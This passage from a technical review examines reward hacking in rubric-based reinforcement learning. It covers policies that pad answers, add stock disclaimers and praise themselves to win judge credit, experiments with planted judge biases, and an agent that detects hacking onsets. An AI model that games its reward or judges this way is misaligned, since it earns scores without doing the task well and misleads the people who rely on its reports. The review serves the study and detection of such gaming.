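| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only dimension that improved, and it is the one a checklist measures most directly. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one (0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science). Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

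The instructions for these rubric-free judgments came close to asking judges to penalise coverage gaming by exhaustive enumeration. They told judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of errors instead of their frequency: one or two minor errors meant a 5, three or four meant a 3, and five or more meant a 1. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims would contain one error and get a 5, while an answer with 60 claims would contain three and get a 3. This is a defensible way to mark medical advice, because each false statement can mislead a patient, but it means that the fall of 0.85 is not evidence that individual claims became less reliable.

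Instructions can change such results greatly. Ryu and colleagues, whose work on precision rewards reproduced the effect with the same instructions, also tried a different set. One of their trained policies beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They did not retest the policy trained on the standard rubric reward, which had won only 3.1% of the time, so we don't know how much different instructions would raise its win rate.

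Some evidence suggests that the judges' instructions don't fully explain their preferences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used its own rubric-free instructions, which also asked judges to consider unnecessary verbosity. In medicine, its two judges preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs where they reached a stable preference. In writing, they preferred the trained model almost every time, so an instruction to consider verbosity evidently doesn't force a judge to prefer the untrained model.

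That study also trained each policy three times from different random seeds, while Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration. The medical reversal appeared on average for both judges, but the first judge's 65.7% had a spread of 13.2 points between seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures of 85.8% and 78.4% could therefore have been quite different in a second run, even if the direction had stayed the same.

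Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the panel's reliability by comparing its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The responses in this test came from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained to exploit a rubric, so, as with e-rater, the agreement may not extend to gamed responses.

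More importantly, the experts marked single criteria and did not compare whole answers without a rubric, so no human directly checked the finding that matters most for coverage gaming. The closest substitute comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a language model to score its medical policy, but on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. The score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after.

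### What the trained policy added

The types of criteria the policy learned to meet suggest how it raised its score. Mahmoud and colleagues split the presence-based criteria (90.2% of the weight) and the absence-based criteria (8.6%) into narrower types, and compared the untrained medical model with the policy at the end of the strong-judge run.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Change in points |
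|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Has a certain style or tone | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |

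Presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while absence-based criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increases were in disclaimers and mentions of a topic, which a policy can supply with stock phrases. Disclaimers hold 8.4% of the weight but account for roughly a fifth of the total gain. Criteria that require a specific fact account for almost half of the gain, so the policy did learn to include more of the relevant information. Deleting every criterion that improved quickly would therefore remove legitimate criteria along with the gamed ones.

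Under the strong judge, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or 2.8 times its original length, and the average science answer grew to 1.6 times its original length. Under the weak judge, the figures were 4.1 times in medicine and 2.4 times in science. As answers grew longer, they contained more factual claims and more false ones.

### Simpson's paradox in the pooled data

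When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts and checkpoints, answers that met more criteria did not seem to contain more false claims. The correlation was zero or negative because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A hypothetical example with two prompts shows how this happens.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
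|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 60% of criteria met, 1 false claim | 70% met, 2 false claims |
| Hard prompt | 20% of criteria met, 4 false claims | 30% met, 5 false claims |

On each prompt, training raises both the rubric score and the number of false claims. Across all four answers, however, the two have a correlation of −0.84, because answers to the hard prompt have low scores and many false claims.

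The remedy is to compare each prompt only with itself. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average across the checkpoints from its value at every checkpoint:

x̃ᵢₜ = xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ

Here xᵢₜ is the value for prompt i at checkpoint t, and x̄ᵢ is that prompt's average. In the invented case, the correlation becomes +1. In the real data, which covered eight checkpoints with 500 prompts for length and 200 for claims, the corrected correlations were as follows:

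| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As answers met more presence-based criteria, they became longer and contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not change. This fits the earlier point about the rating scale. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

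An item analysis of rubric data would need the same correction. An analyst might try to get enough data by pooling similar criteria from different prompts, such as all those about disclaimers. If policies tend to meet these criteria on easy prompts, where their answers are also better, the criteria will appear to discriminate between good and bad answers even if meeting them is unrelated to quality on any single prompt.

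Subtracting the prompt's average doesn't remove every confounder, however. Length, number of claims and rubric score all tend to rise during training, so they will correlate within a prompt even if none affects the others. A stricter analysis would compare answers to the same prompt from the same checkpoint. These runs sampled 16 rollouts per prompt at each update, which is enough to do this.

### Is the balance of criteria to blame?

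Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy's answers got worse because the rubrics reward content much more than they penalise faults. They call their evidence correlational and propose testing the explanation by changing the weights. When Ryu and colleagues raised the weights of absence-based criteria, the trained policy's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. This result counts against a simple version of the explanation, although raising weights cannot help with faults that no criterion mentions.

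The results on HealthBench are also ambiguous. When the panel compared the same two policies on HealthBench prompts without seeing a rubric, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub prompts. One likely reason is that the answers grew only 1.7 times longer on HealthBench, so the judges had less padding to object to. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's own criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, but this balance could not have affected the ratings because the criteria provided no reward during training and the judges did not see them.

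*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether adding up verdicts explained the trained policy's low score on held-out physician criteria. The test kept the wording of every medical criterion and changed only the scoring, so that a group of criteria earned credit only if the response met all of them. This raised the trained policy's score on the held-out criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Limiting the length of responses made them 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. Both scores were still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up verdicts is probably one cause among several.

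The dispute matters for item analysis because the two explanations place the fault in different parts of the scoring. If the rubric lacks criteria against padding and error, statistics on the existing criteria cannot supply them. If the fault lies in adding up the criterion scores, each criterion may be reasonable, and an analyst may find no bad items to remove. Item statistics could in principle detect only the judge's errors, because those are tied to particular criteria.

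### A signal that needs no judge

The reference panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They sampled ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then calculated the same policy's probability of producing those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token is the self-internalization gap. It shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

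Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward. In the weak-judge runs, it stopped improving midway through training, around when the reference reward peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of this peak. Developers could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving until the end, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model to the finished policy. Its target is answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

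## Training runs with a known bias planted in the judge

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the judge made several kinds of error from the first update onwards, so nobody can say when the policy began to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting an error of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus for one known feature that the task doesn't call for and records the bonus separately from the rest of the reward.

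### A clean score plus a bonus

CHERRL uses two judges. One marks the response against the rubric and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other looks only for the planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it and b = 0 if not. The policy is trained on the sum:

training reward = clean score + 0.5b

An answer with a clean score of 0.4 that contains the feature receives 0.9, so it scores higher than an answer with a clean score of 0.8 that lacks the feature. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

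Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run:

- lexical: certain words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask"
- tone: blessings and other warm closing phrases
- self-praise: statements that the response is good or does what the user asked
- format: a rigid three-part structure

They tried each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. That makes eight settings.

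A run counts as hacked only when two signals appear together. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. Since the bonus is always 0.5, this gap is half the share of responses that earn it. The second is the share of top-scoring responses (those with a training reward of at least 0.99) in which a text search finds the feature. After smoothing both signals over five steps, Wang and colleagues look for the first step at which the gap reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the share reaches 15, 20, 25 or 30%. Each of the 12 threshold combinations gives a candidate onset step. They use the most frequent candidate as the onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

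The reward itself partly produces the second signal, because a response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as top-scoring, while a response without it needs 0.99. The first signal avoids this problem because it covers all responses. A gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16 to 24% of responses earn the bonus, which is a reasonable threshold for calling the habit established.

### Onsets and lost performance

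Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in time.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset in steps (range) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
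| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |

The scores come from HealthBench for the first three runs and from IFBench, another test of instruction following, for the other three. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Training without any bonus raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. The tone and lexical runs on HealthBench achieved only a small part of this gain, and the other four runs scored below the untrained model. Self-praise led to the lowest score on both datasets, even though the policy discovered it last.

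A general benchmark could easily have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues think the comparing model may also be biased towards these habits.

Most of the shortcuts spread quickly once they had started, but the format bias spread slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B has trouble producing the structure. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly for each feature in 300 trials, it produced the lexical one every time and the format only 66% of the time.

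### Why some shortcuts come first

Wang and colleagues explain the order of the onsets by how closely each feature accompanies real success. They take the responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and count a clean score above 0.5 as success. The odds ratio is then

OR = (odds of the feature among successful responses) / (odds of the feature among failed responses)

A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers, and a value below 1 means it is more common in failed ones. (The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard tool for detecting DIF, compares two groups in a similar way after matching them on quality.) For example, if 10% of successful answers contain the feature, an odds ratio of 0.91 means about 10.9% of failed answers contain it, and an odds ratio of 0.53 means about 17.3% do.

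On HealthBench, the odds ratios were 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for lexical and 0.57 for self-praise. On VerInstruct, they were 1.09 for lexical, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. Within each dataset, biases with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy first learns the features that accompany good answers, because training reinforces them along with the good answers.

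This slightly overstates the results. Only two of the odds ratios are above 1, and both only just. The clear contrast is between self-praise, which was associated with bad answers and took hold late, and the features that had little relation to success. The odds ratio also pools all prompts, so differences between easy and hard prompts could distort it, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox.

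Wang and colleagues also changed the size of the bonus in two of the settings and report that the relation held throughout. Their own figures contradict this:

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct | Lexical on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | OR 0.88, onset 316 | OR 0.79, onset 133 |
| 0.5 | OR 0.86, onset 301 | OR 0.91, onset 91 |
| 1.0 | OR 0.95, onset 262 | OR 0.87, onset 70 |

With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format bias had the higher odds ratio but appeared much later in training. This may be because the format is difficult to produce, in which case the odds ratio is only one of the factors that determine when a bias appears.

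The arithmetic of GRPO suggests another. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that, when rewards are simply pass or fail, GRPO makes a feature more common if it appears more often in the successful answers to a prompt than in the failed ones. The same algebra works for CHERRL. In a group of N rollouts, let p be the share with the planted feature, d the difference in average clean score between rollouts with and without it, and s the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages of the rollouts with the feature add up to

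N p(1 − p)(d + 0.5) / s

So training favours the feature unless it lowers the clean score by more than half a point. Other things being equal, raising d from −0.1 to +0.1 increases the push towards the feature by half, while raising p from 1% to 4% nearly quadruples it. How often the policy already produces the feature could therefore easily matter more than whether the feature accompanies good answers.

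Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on mathematics problems, with judges that sometimes accept a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 such tricks at different rates before training it with GRPO. For each trick, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the trick with the highest product. Ranking the tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first one exploited in only six of those runs.

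Self-praise that arises without a planted bias also seems to depend on the starting policy. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two policies trained on RubricHub's science prompts. The first had already learned to imitate a teacher's answers written to satisfy the rubric, while the second was prepared differently. At step 600, a search for self-praise and references to the rubric flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses and 1.7% of the second's. When the judge re-marked the flagged responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the first policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

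Wang and colleagues' explanation could still be right, since a feature can be both common and associated with success. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) lends it some support by directly varying the strength of an association. Its policies learned to make needless searches on mathematics problems when a cue in the prompt matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, and mostly did not at 70% or below. But these associations are far stronger than an odds ratio of 1.09.

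CHERRL has one main run per setting, so luck may have affected when onset occurred. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) repeated training runs on coding tasks and found that onset varied a lot under identical settings. Even the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5% on average. The order of steps 68, 91 and 116 in CHERRL could be chance, but the gap between those steps and step 460 probably isn't.

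### Reading the odds ratio as item discrimination

Wang and colleagues did not carry out an item analysis, so the discriminations below are inferred from their odds ratios. If the planted feature were another criterion in the rubric, its odds ratio would measure its discrimination, with the clean score standing in for quality. On an item curve without a guessing floor, the logarithm of the odds ratio is roughly the discrimination, a, times the difference in quality between successful and failed answers. If that difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, as it would be for a normal distribution split at its mean, an odds ratio of 1.09 corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.05 and one of 0.53 to about −0.4. Both are below the 0.3 of the "flat" criterion in the earlier example.

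For the three shortcuts that spread first, an analyst would have seen a criterion with almost no relation to quality. That might be a reason to drop it as uninformative, but plenty of harmless criteria look the same, so the analyst would have had no sign that this one was about to be gamed. A shortcut that correlated more strongly with good answers would look like a sound criterion. If Wang and colleagues are right about the order, the policy would also learn it sooner, so discrimination would be least likely to flag the shortcuts that leave the least time to react.

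Self-praise is the more encouraging case. It did the most damage, but its discrimination was clearly negative about 400 steps before the onset. An analyst who checked for negative values could have caught it early, though not with Yazdani and colleagues' model, which allows only positive values.

All this relies on the clean score, which ordinary training doesn't provide. If we define success by the training reward instead, any answer with the feature and a clean score above zero passes the 0.5 mark, so even self-praise looks like an excellent sign of quality. An item-total correlation avoids this by leaving the criterion out of the total. That works when the judge has one bias that affects only one criterion, but not when the same bias inflates the verdicts on many criteria at once, as a bias toward vague statements might.

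### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test a detector. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading responses from any step, checking for common biases, running Python code and tracking hypotheses. The log it reads contains the step number, prompt, response, total reward and rubric, but not the clean score, the bonus or the verdicts on individual criteria. The agent usually samples the whole run, guesses at a shortcut, measures how often it occurs, and then narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply.

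With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's dates were off by 120 steps in total over the six hacked runs. The format run, where the change was gradual, accounted for 82 of them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps with the same underlying model and by 269 to 420 with Anthropic's models. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help.

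The agent was better at finding when a bias began than at identifying it, so its diagnosis would have misdirected someone trying to repair the judge. On HealthBench, it put the onset of the tone bias at step 75, close to the true 68, but described the problem as padding with commentary. With Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the underlying model, it dated the onset of the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but called it a formatting template.

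The agent can also be far off about when hacking began if it searches carelessly. In a trial during development, a version using another model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints, and placed the VerInstruct lexical onset at step 631 instead of 116. The main test has two larger gaps. It included only runs in which hacking occurred, so we don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm. It also gave the agent the complete log of a finished run. The method relies heavily on comparing early responses with late ones, and a developer who wants to stop a run in time doesn't have the late ones yet.

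### Coverage remains untested

The biases planted in CHERRL concern wording, tone, format and self-praise. Nobody appears to have planted one there that favours coverage or length, or to have applied item discrimination, a guessing model or a DIF test to its logs.

Similar problems have appeared in many runs where no bias was planted. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a small judge wrote overlong replies and put several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses, a small-scale form of exhaustive enumeration. A length-based reward led to other tricks.

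The closest controlled experiment penalises length rather than rewarding it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a per-token penalty from a reward model's score and trained with GRPO, using four random seeds for each penalty size. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning trick in two runs, another trick took over both times, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Removing a criterion because its statistics look bad might likewise move the gaming elsewhere.

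A bias towards coverage would also be harder to plant than a bias towards a stock phrase. *Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones, and concludes that a policy cannot game a reward for correctness through length alone. Under a rubric, longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so by the same rule GRPO favours longer answers. CHERRL's clean score also comes from a rubric, so padding that happened to meet criteria would raise it and leave the gap between the two rewards unchanged, and the onset rule would not detect the padding. Two of the researchers checked the clean score by hand and differed from the judge by 0.095 on average, but they used the same rubrics. A planted test of coverage would need a clean score that doesn't come from the rubric.

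## A reward built from item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues use an item response model to build the reward itself, rather than to inspect an existing one. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), replaces the weighted share of met criteria with an estimate of the response's latent quality. The estimate comes entirely from the judge's verdicts, so its resistance to coverage gaming depends on what those verdicts have in common.

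### From verdicts to an estimate of quality

RRT gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and assumes that a response of quality q meets the criterion with probability

P = Φ(a(q − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape much like the logistic curve.

To score a response, RRT assumes that quality, q, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For every possible q, it multiplies the height of this bell curve at q by the probability that a response of that quality would receive the verdicts this one received. The q with the largest product becomes the reward, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual.

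Suppose a rubric has two criteria, both with a = 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2.

| Criteria met | Share met | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the easier one | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the harder one | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1.4 |

An equally weighted sum gives the two middle responses the same reward, while RRT separates them. Such ties waste information in GRPO. RRT removed only some of them, reducing the share of tied pairs in groups of eight medical responses from 5.8% to 3.6%.

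This reward does not use the weights that the rubric's writer assigned. In the rubric for the feverish baby, the instruction to see a doctor today had more than three times the weight of mentioning fluids. Under RRT, the instruction's influence depends only on its difficulty and discrimination.

Surprising verdicts have the most influence. If a response had a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it pulls the estimate up nine times as hard as missing it would pull it down. At a 90% chance, missing it pulls nine times as hard as meeting it. This could hurt concise answers. If nearly every response about the baby mentions fluids, an otherwise good response that leaves them out loses a lot, even if the parent didn't need the advice.

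With a logistic curve, RRT would rank responses by the sum of the discriminations (a) of the criteria they meet. This is an ordinary weighted sum with a in place of the writer's weights. With the normal curve, a criterion's influence also depends on its difficulty and on the response's estimated quality. Under either curve, meeting one more criterion raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same, even if the response meets it only through padding.

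### Estimating discrimination from a criterion's wording

Eight rollouts are too few to estimate a slope, and because they come from a single policy, they are also too similar. Tristan Lopez notes in *The Item Discrimination Index* that the index, a classical statistic, is low when the examinees span a narrow range or the test is too easy or too hard for them, so it describes the sample more than the item.

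Yazdani and colleagues get around the shortage of data with a small neural network. A fixed language model first converts the prompt and the criterion into lists of numbers, and the network uses these to predict a and b. It can therefore supply values for a criterion that no response has faced before. Yazdani and colleagues fitted the network to stored verdicts before training the policy, then updated it at every step:

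1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and GPT-5.5 marks every criterion.
2. RRT uses the current values of a and b to estimate the quality of each response, and GRPO trains the policy on these estimates.
3. Holding the quality estimates fixed, one small adjustment to the network makes its predicted probabilities fit the new verdicts better.

This alternation is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with unobserved quantities. It keeps the estimates current as the policy changes. The RRT calculation adds only 2.8 seconds to a medical training step of about 38 minutes. A penalty on (log a)² pulls each discrimination towards 1, so an estimate departs from the average only when the data support it.

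The procedure is circular in the same way as an item-total correlation, because the verdicts determine the quality estimates used to judge how well each criterion appears to discriminate. A criterion gets a high discrimination parameter *a* if responses that meet it also tend to meet the others.

The network predicted difficulty moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 between its predictions and the rates at which responses failed the criteria. Yazdani and colleagues report no such comparison for discrimination, but indirect evidence suggests that their discrimination values carried little information. They hid one verdict at a time, predicted it from the others, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen met criterion than to an unmet one. Guessing would score 50%. The full model scored 79.5%, and a version with discrimination fixed at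 a = 1 for every criterion scored 79.4%. When the fit included the verdict being predicted, the full model led by 0.7 points in a similar comparison.

### Choosing criteria by Fisher information

Judging is the slowest part of rubric training and took about 64% of a typical medical step under ordinary GRPO. RRT can reduce this work by selecting the criteria whose verdicts should reveal the most about quality. It measures their expected value with Fisher information, which for this model is

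I(q) = a² φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(q − b)

where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The information is greatest when the difficulty of the criterion equals the quality of the response. For a = 1, it is 0.64 at that point, 0.44 when quality and difficulty are one unit apart, and 0.13 when they are two units apart. Doubling a quadruples the maximum, but it also makes the information drop faster with distance.

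RRT adds up the information that each unjudged criterion would provide about the eight responses, sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, revises the quality estimates and repeats. On responses from trained policies, it could leave 21.0% of criteria unjudged while its advantages kept a correlation of 0.95 with those from the full rubric. Random selection could leave out 10.0%, and selection by discrimination alone 13.0%. On two of the four datasets, selection by discrimination did no better than random selection, so difficulty provided most of the benefit.

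Yazdani and colleagues then trained policies with only half of the criteria judged. The average share of criteria met was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging and roughly a point below RRT with full judging. Judging half of the criteria reduced judge requests by 49% and shortened medical and science training steps by about a quarter.

The same statistics have worked well where gaming is less of a concern. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a two-parameter item response model and Fisher information to choose benchmark questions for language models. Their 100-question samples contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random samples. They also used a language model's estimated ability on one benchmark to predict its rank on another. With 100 random questions, the average error in rank was 16.9 when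 they estimated ability by accuracy and 10.6 when they used the item response model.

That study used questions with answer keys and fitted their parameters to data from 102 different models. Nobody trained the tested models to raise their ability estimates. In RRT, however, the examinees are near-copies of each other, a judge supplies the verdicts, and the estimates are the training reward. Selecting criteria by information could even make gaming easier. If the instruction to see a doctor doesn't correlate with the rest of the baby rubric, its estimated discrimination will be low and the judge may never mark it.

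### Three assumptions and how well they held

RRT assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one shared trait and that the chance of meeting each criterion rises with that trait. It also assumes local independence, which means that among responses of equal quality, meeting one criterion doesn't change the chance of meeting another.

Together, these assumptions rule out coverage gaming. If a response's chance of meeting each criterion depended only on its quality, a policy could not raise its expected reward without producing better responses. Yazdani and colleagues prove that the ordinary weighted sum would also rise with quality under these assumptions. In theory, RRT improves on that sum by extracting more information about the trait from the same verdicts, whatever that trait is.

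The shared trait exists but is weak. Within a single prompt, the average correlation between two criteria's verdicts was 0.04 in medicine and at most 0.12 elsewhere. When Yazdani and colleagues compared responses on the same criterion, the other verdicts predicted the hidden one with 65.8% accuracy on the measure described above. Averaging the other verdicts was equally accurate.

They also split each rubric in half at random and ranked the same responses by each half. For the weighted sum, the rank correlation between halves ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, depending on the dataset. RRT raised it to between 0.25 and 0.28. Without ties, even a correlation of 0.28 would mean that the two halves ordered only about 64% of response pairs the same way.

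The assumption of local independence fit the data better. The estimated trait accounted for 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the agreement beyond what the model predicts was between criteria with similar wording, which probably measure the same thing. Between 6 and 11% of pairs were met together unusually rarely compared with the model's predictions. Under true local independence, only 5% of pairs would be unusual, counting both those met together too rarely and those met together too often. Some criteria may conflict, such as one that requires detail and another that requires brevity, which could explain the difference.

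The assumption that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion went untested, because the network adds 0.05 to an output that is already positive and so cannot produce a negative discrimination. More importantly, none of these checks could identify the trait that the criteria share. If thorough responses meet most criteria and brief ones meet few, the criteria could pass every check while measuring thoroughness rather than quality.

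### Higher rubric scores and shorter responses

Yazdani and colleagues trained three policies on four datasets: RubricHub's medical prompts, RubricHub's science prompts, the science prompts of Gunjal and colleagues, and *RubricBench*, which has human-written rubrics. The table gives the share of criteria met, averaged across the four datasets.

| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
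| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49.5% | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.4% | 53.7% | 53.8% |

RRT beat GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B and was about level with it on the other two policies. On Qwen3.5-4B, it also did slightly better than POW3R and DIVA, which reweight criteria by how much their verdicts vary. Most of the improvement in medicine and science came on criteria that the untrained policy often missed. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point lead could partly be luck.

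RRT's lead over GRPO also depended on the network. A simpler version of RRT, which took difficulties from observed pass rates and set every discrimination to 1, performed about as well as GRPO. No run combined predicted difficulties with equal discriminations, so we can't tell whether estimating discrimination helped the policy.

The result most relevant to coverage gaming is that RRT's median response was shorter than GRPO's in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. Averaged over the datasets, the medians were between 10.6% and 47.9% shorter, depending on the policy. On Qwen3.5-2B, GRPO increased the average median length by 134% and RRT by 22%, yet the resulting policies met nearly the same share of criteria. Much of GRPO's extra text evidently added no reward beyond what RRT's shorter answers received.

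The lengths for Qwen3.5-4B are harder to interpret because it writes out its reasoning before answering. Yazdani and colleagues included this reasoning in the token counts but removed it before judging, so some of the reduction may have come from text that wasn't judged. This doesn't apply to the other two policies, which answered directly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed with a length limit that shorter answers are not necessarily better. Changing the weights of its medical rubric didn't help either. The score on held-out physician criteria was 25.3, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary reward.

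Yazdani and colleagues did not collect any rubric-free judgments, which could have shown whether RRT's shorter answers were also better. They also scored answers by counting criteria when they tested on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and *ResearchQA*, where RRT's average lead over GRPO was between 0.1 and 0.7 points. No reference panel re-marked the verdicts. The researchers chose each final checkpoint for its high criterion score on validation prompts, which favoured whatever the rubrics rewarded.

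The runs may have been too short to reveal much gaming. The selected checkpoints came from steps 45 to 170, whereas the reference reward in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run kept rising until update 250. The shorter responses are encouraging, but we don't know whether RRT would resist gaming in a longer run.

### When the judge's errors follow length

Yazdani and colleagues tested RRT against judging errors by flipping some verdicts. They compared the resulting advantages with those computed from the share of criteria met before the flips, using a similarity measure that is 100% when the two sets of advantages point in the same direction. For this test, they fitted a and b directly to each rubric's corrupted verdicts instead of using the network. The table shows RRT's lead over the plain share of criteria met at the second-highest error level in their main comparison, with about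 the same number of flipped verdicts in every row.

| Where the errors fell | RRT's lead in points | Settings clearly ahead | Settings clearly behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of criteria, in both directions | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Subsets of criteria chosen by their text | +1.3 to +2.0 | 8 each | 0 |
| All criteria, lenient errors only | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| All criteria, in both directions | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
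| Longer responses, lenient errors only | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |

RRT did best when the errors affected only some criteria. Verdicts on those criteria then don't match those on the rest of the rubric, so the criteria's estimated discriminations fall and their verdicts count for less. This helps protect against a judge that misreads particular criteria.

If the judge becomes more lenient as responses get longer, its errors raise many verdicts on the same long responses. Verdicts on different criteria then agree more than they should, and the model treats this agreement as evidence of quality. Of the errors in the table, this is the closest to coverage gaming, and RRT did worst on it relative to the plain score.

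A difference of 1.2 points is small compared with the damage the errors caused. In medicine, errors on 30% of the criteria reduced the plain score's similarity from 100% to 49.7%, while RRT's was 55.7%. The length result therefore points to a kind of error that RRT cannot correct, but it is not evidence that RRT does much additional harm.

The test also treated the clean verdicts as correct, so it could not detect padding or enumeration that is credited through correct verdicts.

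### When coverage is what the criteria share

An invented example shows how an item model can go wrong even when the rubric is judged correctly. Six responses answer the same prompt, three concisely and three exhaustively. An expert who hasn't seen the rubric rates their quality from 1 to 7.

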